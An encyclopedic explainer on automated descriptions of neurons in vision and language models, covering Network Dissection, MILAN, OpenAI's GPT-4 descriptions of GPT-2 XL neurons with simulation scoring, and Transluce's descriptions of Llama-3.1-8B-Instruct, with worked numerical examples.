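# Automated descriptions of language model neurons and public interfaces for inspecting them

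## What a neuron is and what describing one means

Automated neuron description is a technique from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A language model (the explainer) receives evidence about one small unit inside another network (the subject model) and writes a phrase describing what that unit responds to. Repeating this for every unit produces a kind of index to the subject model that people can search in plain words. They can also look up which units are active while the subject model answers a question, and alter those units to see how the answer changes.

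Researchers describe neurons because a model's answers reveal little about how it produced them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives biased heuristics and deception as examples of what may be hard to detect from outputs. Researchers inspected neurons by hand for years, but they cannot do this for networks with tens of billions of parameters.

Most of the work comes from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), OpenAI and the research organisation Transluce. CSAIL researchers built MILAN (2022), which labels neurons in image models; FIND (2023), a set of test functions for comparing labelling methods; and MAIA (2024), an agent that runs its own experiments on a network. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. In October 2024 Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,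 a chat model from Meta, and opened a public interface to them called Monitor. Sarah Schwettmann co-wrote the MILAN, FIND, MAIA and Transluce papers. She moved from MIT to Transluce, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) mention in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP block

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. "Submissions are due September 1st" becomes eight tokens, with "Sub" split from "missions" and "1" from "st". Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family.

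The 8B model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which processes the vector at each token position on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after layer i

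r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers have written to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and those scores determine the next token.

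### A neuron in Llama's gated MLP

Inside the MLP block, the model expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then projects them back to 4,096. A neuron is one of the 14,336 coordinates in the middle, and its activation is its value at a particular token in a text.

Where activations are measured affects whether individual coordinates are likely to be meaningful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately in the middle of the block, which favours aligning meaningful features with individual coordinates during training. The residual stream has no similarly favoured axes, since one could rotate them and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

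In older transformers a neuron had one vector of input weights. Llama uses a gated design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced, with three weight matrices per block where the original had two. (Shazeer showed that it lowered prediction error, offered no theory of why, and credited "divine benevolence".) Each neuron now has two input vectors, w₁ and w₂, and its activation is

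a = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here z is the residual stream as it enters the block, and a dot product such as w₁·z measures how strongly z points along w₁. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero, and its output never goes below about −0.28. So w₁ acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as w₂·z.

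Take a toy neuron that reads a stream of only two numbers, with w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1):

| z | w₁·z | SiLU(w₁·z) | w₂·z | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 3.93 | 2 | +7.86 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 3.93 | −2 | −7.86 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 |

The gate is equally open in the top two rows, which differ only in the sign of w₂·z. In the bottom row the gate is nearly shut, so the output is small. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports, however, a neuron in the model OLMo-7B for which such small values did matter.

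A strongly negative activation therefore matters as much as a strongly positive one. The model multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector and adds the product to the residual stream, so a negative value subtracts that vector. The sign of the activation is the neuron's polarity, and the neuron can respond to quite different things in each polarity. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(w₁·z) is close to w₁·z, so the activation is roughly the product of two dot products. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that such a neuron is in effect selective for the sum of its input vectors when its activation is positive, and for their difference, a nearly perpendicular direction, when it is negative. In the toy neuron, these two directions are the first and second coordinates of z.

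*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the write-up of Transluce's project, reports a Llama neuron whose activation is most negative on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". The two sides are plainly related here, but the formula doesn't require them to be, and Transluce describes each side separately.

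The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron has two polarities, so there are 917,504 things to describe. Each neuron also has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the neurons together hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. Transluce labels a neuron by layer, number and sign, as in L23/N8079-.

### Exemplars and descriptions

Nobody can tell what a neuron means by looking at 12,288 weights, so the usual evidence is a set of exemplars, which are texts (or images, for a vision model) on which the neuron is strongly active. Transluce's researchers found exemplars by running a large collection of web pages and chat conversations through Llama and keeping the excerpts with the most extreme activations.

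The exemplars for one displayed neuron include a user's request for a Python function that computes an "upper confidence bound", a list of important Q-learning settings that starts with the learning rate, and an abstract about steering a vehicle with "off-policy" learning. All three concern reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The explainer's description is: "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning (e.g., 'off-policy', 'learning', 'confidence rate')." A human expert also described the neuron as responding to terms related to reinforcement learning, and gave examples including "efficiency", "policy", "converge" and "outcome measures".

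Both descriptions have a simulation score, which is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a simulator model predicts from the description alone. The machine's description scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74. The machine's description uses the odd phrase "confidence rate", which is not a standard term in reinforcement learning. The displayed exemplars contain only "confidence bound" and "learning rate", so the explainer may have combined two highlighted words. This wording hardly lowers the score, because the simulator can predict activations from just the right topic and roughly the right words.

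### Neurons with several meanings

The reinforcement-learning neuron is easy to describe because its exemplars share a subject. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be the exception in large language models.

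That paper also developed the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In the paper's small demonstration, a network has to represent five concepts in two dimensions. If the concepts are rarely present together, training can arrange them like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Their positions along the horizontal axis are then 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A neuron that measured the horizontal axis would have higher activation for three of the concepts and lower activation for the other two, so a one-line description of it would be wrong or useless. The overlap also causes interference, because reading out one concept picks up 0.31 of its neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as the two seldom occur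 at once.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Two concepts in a two-dimensional space can have perpendicular directions, but if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to both concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition as the cause. Some accounts, including Feldhus and Kopf's survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), treat these neurons as the direct result of superposition.

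A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to recover the underlying directions. It converts a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the nonzero ones. Each position in the list is a dictionary feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one number per token, so an explainer can describe it in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether neurons or features are the better unit.

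### Three claims in one description

"This neuron is about reinforcement learning" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

It can mean that texts on reinforcement learning activate the neuron. This is an input-side description, which is what Transluce's explainer generated. Anyone can check it by running new texts through Llama and measuring the neuron's activations.

It can also mean that the neuron, once active, makes the model more likely to talk about reinforcement learning. That would be an output-side description, which the exemplars do not support. The neuron's output vector might raise the probability of words like "reward", lower it, or mainly affect neurons in later layers. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its own method and gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods, which could be preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count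 of sentences. Gerstner and Schütze describe some neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream and write more of it, and others that detect a direction and remove it. Two neurons, one of each kind, could have the same exemplars, description and score but push the output in opposite ways. Finding out how a neuron affects the output requires changing its activation and observing what the model predicts (steering), or examining its output vector.

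The sentence can also mean that Llama relies on this neuron when it handles reinforcement learning, for example when explaining Q-learning to a student. A known effect on the output would not establish this, because other neurons may supply the same information or the effect may be too small to change any answer. Evidence would have to come from ablation, which means setting the neuron to zero or to its average value while the model works on such questions, along with some account of the circuit, the small group of connected units that produces the behaviour. Choi and colleagues do not claim this. They write that their descriptions cover what a neuron represents and leave open how the model reaches its decisions.

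All three kinds of evidence exist for L23/N8079-. Its automatic description is the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues gave Llama fifty questions that each asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer, and L23/N8079- had the highest estimate in a group of neurons whose descriptions all mention capitals. Then they multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. In a majority of the questions, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This measured effect on the output is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the step from state to capital. However, the questions all had the same form, and the neuron may do something else in other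 kinds of text.

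## Descriptions written from the images that excite a neuron

Researchers first automated neuron description in image models, where the exemplars are pictures that people can compare by eye. Most of these models are convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Its activation is therefore a grid of numbers, one per position, that shows which parts of the image the neuron responded to.

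### Labels from a fixed list

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) described neurons by matching them to labelled visual concepts. It used Broden, a collection of images assembled for the purpose, with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the researchers kept only the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% across the collection. They compared this region with the region of every concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000 and the two share 400, the IoU is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11.

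The neuron's label was the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeded 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach this low threshold when they share about 8% of their pixels, so a neuron labelled "lamp" may respond mostly to other things.

The same paper has evidence that neurons are worth describing one at a time. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and randomly rotated the axes of the space they span. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted for it would classify images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80%. The original neurons therefore match recognisable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do.

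A method that picks labels from a fixed list can't name a concept that is missing from the list. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels fitted, counting only neurons that people could interpret. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer but 37% in the first. For labels written by humans, the figures were 91% and 82%. Early layers respond to simple patterns, and Broden had too few colour and texture concepts to describe most of them.

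Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined the listed concepts into formulas using AND, OR and NOT. They built the formulas one concept at a time with beam search, keeping the ten best at each step. This method can miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out. For 512 neurons in a scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring". The longer formula added pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and others, and excluded football fields, which showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. Its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

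Mu and Andreas could use these formulas to predict how the classifier would behave. One neuron that made the classifier more likely to answer "swimming hole" had a formula for water that is not blue. When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the classifier changed its answer to "grotto".

Another neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person looking at the images can see that the neuron detects vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search returned three things that have them. Mu and Andreas caution that a missing explanation does not prove that a model doesn't represent a concept. This matters most to someone checking a model for unexpected behaviour, because a concept nobody expected won't be on the list of labels.

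### How MILAN chooses a phrase

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes MILAN, a system that generates a free-form phrase for each neuron, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels.

MILAN takes the 15 images that most activate a neuron and masks each one to highlight only the regions where the neuron's activation is above its 0.99 quantile, or in the top 1%. The masked images form the exemplar set E. A captioning model then estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the highlighted regions with the phrase d. Hernandez and colleagues adapted this model from one that captions single photographs, so that it processes all 15 images together and attends mostly to the highlighted regions. A small language model estimates p(d), the probability that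 a person would use the phrase regardless of which neuron they were describing.

The phrase with the highest p(d | E) tends to be too general, because people tend to describe images in general terms. For one AlexNet neuron that responds specifically to text on screens, they wrote "text". In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez makes the same point about dogs. A network may have many dog neurons, so "dog" is accurate for each of them but does not distinguish them as "the left side of ears on German shepherds" would.

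MILAN therefore looks for a phrase with high pointwise mutual information, which is log p(d | E) − log p(d). This quantity is large when the phrase is much more probable for this neuron than for neurons in general. At full strength, however, the second term penalises common words such as "the" and produces broken English. Hernandez and colleagues reduced its weight and scored each phrase by

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

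They also limited the choice to 50 candidates, which they found by beam search using p(d | E) alone, and used the score only to rerank them.

Here is how three candidates for the screen neuron would compare, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Candidate | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | Mutual information | Score with weight 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
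| text | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| text on screens | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 4.79 | −1.29 |
| screens text letters | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 5.30 | −6.31 |

"Text" has the highest probability given the images, so an ordinary captioner would output it. "Text on screens" is a little less probable for these images but a hundred times rarer overall, so it scores much higher on mutual information. The garbled third phrase scores higher still, because hardly anyone would write it about any neuron. With the weight at 0.2, "text on screens" ranks first and the garbled phrase ranks last. The garbled phrase would probably not have been among the 50 candidates anyway.

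### Agreement with human descriptions

Both of MILAN's models need examples of how people describe neurons. Hernandez and colleagues collected them for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models, including image classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer. Three paid annotators described each neuron from its 15 masked images, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions.

To test MILAN on a network, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on the other networks and used BERTScore to compare its phrases with the human ones. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed the measure to recognise paraphrases. It uses a language model to turn each token of both sentences into a vector that reflects the token's context, then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other sentence. The average similarity over the candidate's tokens gives precision, the average over the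 reference's tokens gives recall, and the score combines the two. Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version in which two random sentences score about 0. Some scores for MILAN's competitors are close to 0, which suggests that Hernandez and colleagues used this version.

| Network tested | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
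| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN has the highest score in every row, but the captioner alone accounts for most of its lead over Network Dissection. Mutual information adds between 0.01 and 0.08. BERTScore compares wording, and the formulas from Compositional Explanations, which are strings of nouns joined by OR, don't look much like an annotator's sentences. Their near-zero scores therefore don't mean that they were wrong about the neurons.

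MILAN was also tested on kinds of network it had not been trained on. It scored 0.28 on ResNet152 after training on AlexNet neurons, and 0.35 on AlexNet after training on ResNet152 neurons. Training on all the convolutional networks gave 0.34 on the vision transformer. The lowest score, 0.27, came from training on image generators and testing on classifiers. Some descriptions were wrong, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Others were vague ("similar color patterns"), described the background instead of the highlighted region, or omitted part of what the neuron responds to, such as cupcakes for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

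The meaning of these scores depends on the human descriptions, which vary a lot. According to an appendix to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), annotators who described the same neuron agreed at a BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27. The Lily Weng Lab at UC San Diego, which developed a competing method, found that labeling every neuron "depictions" matches the human descriptions better than any of the automatic methods it compared, so a high score is not good evidence that a description is right about a particular neuron. Hernandez and colleagues present the scores as a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether descriptions help people learn something useful about a model.

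### Three uses of the descriptions

They tried this in three ways, first by testing which kinds of neuron matter to a classifier. They described every neuron in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet152, and ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives or how different in meaning the words were. Then they deleted neurons in that order, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of object photographs. Accuracy fell faster than under random deletion when they began with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they began with those whose descriptions combined unrelated things.

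Neurons with a mixed response are not necessarily less useful. They were most common in late layers, while neurons whose descriptions contain adjectives were most common in early layers. Deleting an early neuron disturbs everything the network computes afterwards, so some of the difference in the effect of deletion may come from the neurons' position and not from what they detect.

The second use was an audit of 12 classifiers, published by other researchers, that had been trained on a version of ImageNet with all faces blurred for privacy. Hernandez and colleagues generated descriptions of a set of neurons in these models and in counterparts trained on the ordinary images. They searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the matches by hand. They found 213 face-selective neurons in the models trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained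 on blurred faces, only a third fewer. A few neurons in the models trained on blurred faces appeared to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, although they responded to others too.

This is a good use of an index, because the search narrowed thousands of neurons down to a number that people could check. The counts leave out any face neuron that MILAN described in other words. They are also based only on what excites the neurons, not on how the neurons affect the model's output.

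In the third experiment, the researchers changed a model and measured the effect. They trained a ResNet18 on ten classes of images and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images, so the network could learn to classify images by reading the name. In the test images, the name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without these misleading names.

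MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues deleted these neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to accuracy on ordinary validation images. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 4.9 points, a little under half of the lost accuracy. However, they chose to stop at 13 by looking at the misleading pictures, which someone repairing a real model may not have. Their rule for stopping without those pictures deletes 8 neurons and gains 3.1 points.

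As a control, they applied the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of description, and gained less than 1 point. So the descriptions did help to find neurons that contributed to the error. But MILAN may have used the label "text" too often. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) ran MILAN on 512 neurons of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and it labelled 168 of them simply "text". The paper's own method used that label about 50 times and otherwise gave more specific concepts. If MILAN also overused the label on ResNet18, the figure of 300 overstates how many of the network's neurons were dedicated to text.

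### The assumption that the top images are enough

MILAN's description of a neuron depends entirely on 15 images. If researchers choose them from a set of 50,000, the description is based on 0.03% of the set, all of it images that activate the neuron most strongly. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the regions shown in these images do not fully characterise a neuron, and they call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. They justify using the regions on the grounds that earlier studies had obtained useful results from the same kind of evidence.

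Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that comparison with human descriptions cannot reveal what the top images leave out, because the annotators see the same images. A description can agree perfectly with the annotators and still be wrong about the moderate activations that make up most of a neuron's activity. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticised the logical formulas on similar grounds, and divided each neuron's activations into several ranges with a separate formula for each.

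Most later methods, including Transluce's, kept the assumption. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) replaced MILAN's specially trained captioner with general-purpose models, but its method still starts by captioning the images that activate the neuron most. It then proposes five descriptions and adds a check that MILAN lacks, generating ten new images from each description and running them through the network to see which set activates the neuron most. A wrong description can fail this check even if it fits all the original images.

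## Descriptions scored by how well they predict activations

In May 2023 OpenAI introduced a way to score a neuron's description without comparing it to one written by a person. A predictor given only the description estimates how active the neuron will be on each token of a new text, and the description scores higher the closer these estimates are to the real activations. Comparing a machine's description with a person's shows only how similar they are, and both could be wrong about the neuron.

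The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 described as responding to citations. In one of the texts, a sentence about Moses being commanded to preserve some books is followed by "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)". Someone given only this description would expect the neuron to be active on the reference and inactive on most of the sentence. If the neuron were active on "commanded", the description would score lower.

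GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, far too many for people to describe and score by hand. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 as both the explainer, which writes the descriptions, and the simulator, which uses them to predict activations.

### Writing the description

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, recorded every activation, and kept the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and its activation.

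According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI simplified the activations in this list by setting negative values to zero and converting the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If a neuron was active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt also singled out the tokens with non-zero values so that GPT-4 didn't have to find them among long runs of zeros. Discarding negative values loses little information in GPT-2 XL, whose activations never go far below zero, but in a gated model such as Llama it would remove one of each neuron's two polarities.

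### Turning probabilities into a predicted activation

The simulator's prompt contains the description and a new text, again with one token per line. In place of each activation is the word "unknown". GPT-4 doesn't write any numbers. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including at the positions where "unknown" appears. OpenAI's code takes the 15 most probable tokens at each of these positions, discards everything except the numbers 0 to 10, and computes the expected value

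predicted activation = Σ k · p(k) / Σ p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of the number k.

Suppose GPT-4 gives "unknown" a probability of 0.60, "0" and "7" 0.10 each, and "8" 0.20. The probabilities of the three numbers add up to 0.40, so dividing by 0.40 rescales them to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The predicted activation is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.50 × 8 = 5.75. Although GPT-4 would never write 5.75 itself, the value reflects GPT-4's uncertainty about whether the neuron is active at all.

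The word "unknown" also saves a great deal of computation. Because it fills every position, GPT-4 never receives a real activation for the text, and the code can read the predictions for all tokens from a single pass. The prompt starts with worked examples that switch from "unknown" to numbers partway through a text, so a number is always a plausible next token.

Outside researchers could not copy this method exactly because OpenAI's public interface did not return GPT-4's token probabilities. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator instead.

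### A correlation worked by hand

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The calculation subtracts the mean from each list of activations, multiplies the two lists together token by token, and adds up the products. It then divides that total by the square root of the product of the two mean-subtracted lists' sums of squares.

For example, suppose a neuron's real activations on a four-token text are 0, 0, 10 and 2, and a simulator predicts 0, 1, 8 and 1. The real activations have a mean of 3, so their deviations from it are −3, −3, 7 and −1, and the squares of these deviations add up to 68. The predictions have a mean of 2.5 and deviations of −2.5, −1.5, 5.5 and −1.5, whose squares add up to 41. Multiplying each real deviation by the predicted deviation for the same token gives 7.5, 4.5, 38.5 and 1.5, which add up to 52. The score is 52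 / √(68 × 41), or 0.98.

| Predictions for real activations 0, 0, 10, 2 | Sum of products | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | 52 | 0.98 |
| 0, 8, 1, 1 | −18 | −0.34 |
| 5, 5, 6, 5 | 7 | 0.98 |

The second simulator predicted the peak one token too early, and its score is negative. The third predicted almost the same activation everywhere and was wrong by 5 on two of the four tokens. It still scores 0.98 because its one slightly higher value is on the right token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the correlation unchanged.

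This is partly for convenience, because the scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary and a description such as "citations" contains no information about the size of the neuron's activations. But it also means that a high score is evidence about where a neuron is more active and where it is less active, not about how large its activations are.

OpenAI computed one correlation over all the tokens of either five random excerpts or five random excerpts plus five that strongly activate the neuron. Most neurons are rarely active, so five random excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. Adding the strongly activating excerpts makes the score less noisy, but also makes it depend more on the neuron's strongest activations. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that works on random text, but including these excerpts still lets researchers test the method on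 part of its behaviour.

### Scores for GPT-2 XL

The average score was only about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused OpenAI's data. The score is a correlation, so its square gives the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling. This share is about 2% for a score of 0.15 and 64% for a score of 0.8. Just over 1,000 neurons, or one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting, and Lee and colleagues found that most were in the early layers.

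Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Many neurons in GPT-2 XL respond largely to particular tokens, so the researchers also tried predicting activations from a table of each neuron's average activation on each token. Neurons whose descriptions predicted activations better than the table were good candidates for responding to something subtler than particular tokens. OpenAI says it found neurons that respond to similes this way.

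A low score can be due to a poor description, a poor simulator, or a neuron that no short phrase describes. OpenAI's experiments contain some evidence on each.

Contractors wrote descriptions of neurons as a baseline, and theirs scored higher on average than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's low scores were partly due to the quality of its descriptions. But *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that the human descriptions also scored low. Better descriptions would have raised the average score, but most neurons' activations would still have been hard to predict from them.

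Larger simulators did better, but Atkinson and Feucht report that none reached human performance. Chen later gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev's average score was 0.197, compared with 0.160 for OpenAI's original simulations of the same neurons using the same descriptions. Most of the gain came from better predictions of which excerpts activated a neuron overall, and little from better ranking of the tokens within an excerpt.

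To test the third possibility, the researchers searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe than individual neurons. They started from a random direction, generated a description of it, and used the description to simulate its activations. Then they held the predictions fixed, adjusted the direction to increase the correlation, and repeated the cycle. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A large increase is not surprising, because the search maximised the same score that the researchers used to judge it, and it does not establish that GPT-2 XL uses these directions. It does show that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions in that layer well, which makes using neurons as the unit a likely cause of many low scores.

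### Attempts to raise the score

Many of the descriptions were too broad. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, found a neuron that responds to "don't stop". According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the description "stop" can score well for such a unit because it correctly predicts activity wherever "don't stop" appears, and the few excerpts in the test may not include "stop" without "don't".

OpenAI addressed this by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, running them through GPT-2 XL, and prompting GPT-4 to revise the description based on the activations. For the "don't stop" neuron, a useful counterexample would be "The bus will stop here". If the neuron is inactive on that sentence, the description "stop" is too broad. These revisions raised scores, as did training the subject model with a different activation function. More capable explainers also raised scores, but the gains were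 slow.

Lee and colleagues changed only the format of the evidence. Writing an activation after every token takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and makes the text hard to read. In their simplest alternative, they gave GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

| Explainer | Neurons | Original format | Excerpt and list |
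| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Random | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-3.5 | Previously above 0.35 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4 | Random | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4 | Previously above 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.225 |

The new format helped GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference to GPT-4, which apparently could already process the interleaved numbers. The last row also shows how much a score depends on the rest of the procedure. Every neuron in that row had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release, but the average was 0.228 when Lee and colleagues reran the original format with a weaker simulator and no revision step. Some of the earlier high scores were probably also due to luck.

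### Tests of the score itself

Correlation is a stand-in for something more demanding, which is whether the predicted activations could replace the real ones inside GPT-2 XL. OpenAI tested this by ablation. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL with one neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions and measured how far its probabilities for the next token moved from their normal values. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The ablation score is

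1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation).

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the simulated activations produce an average divergence of 0.002 and the constant produces 0.008, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.008, or 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0. This score depends on the scale of the predictions, so the researchers first converted them from the 0–10 scale to the neuron's own units.

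Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found correlation a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used correlation because ablation took a lot of compute. This agreement makes the simulation score a more credible measure of a neuron's activity. It does not show that "citations" describes the neuron's effect on the output, because the test puts the predicted activations back into the model without measuring their effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested that separately and found that even OpenAI's highest-confidence descriptions had little or no causal efficacy.

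OpenAI's researchers also considered whether descriptions might score well through wording that helps GPT-4 predict activations but means nothing to a person. They asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

The correct description of a real neuron is unknown, so the researchers built 19 "neuron puzzles", made-up patterns of activation that each follow a known rule against which a description can be checked. Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare prompt formats by converting each description and the true rule into vectors and measuring their cosine similarity. With GPT-4 as explainer, the original format scored 0.856 and the excerpt with a list scored 0.866, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The measure has a narrow range in practice, so these scores are less impressive than they look. GPT-3.5's descriptions of random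 GPT-2 XL neurons had a similarity of 0.82 to the ones OpenAI had published, even though nobody had described most of those neurons well.

### The release and later uses

OpenAI published the descriptions, scores and activations for every neuron, along with its code and a website for viewing them, so other researchers could test and rescore the descriptions without repeating the most expensive steps. The explanation method is still available for newer models on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, where Johnny Lin's adaptation is called *oai_token-act-pair*.

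The 2023 scores are specific to GPT-4 and one set of prompts, but the procedure has stayed in use longer than either. In the same year, researchers began applying it to dictionary features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied it to all 4,096 features of one dictionary. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) adapted the procedure to image models and replaced the language-model simulator with a formula. If a neuron is described as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, its predicted activation is w₁ times the probability that the image shows a dog plus w₂ times the probability that it shows a pet.

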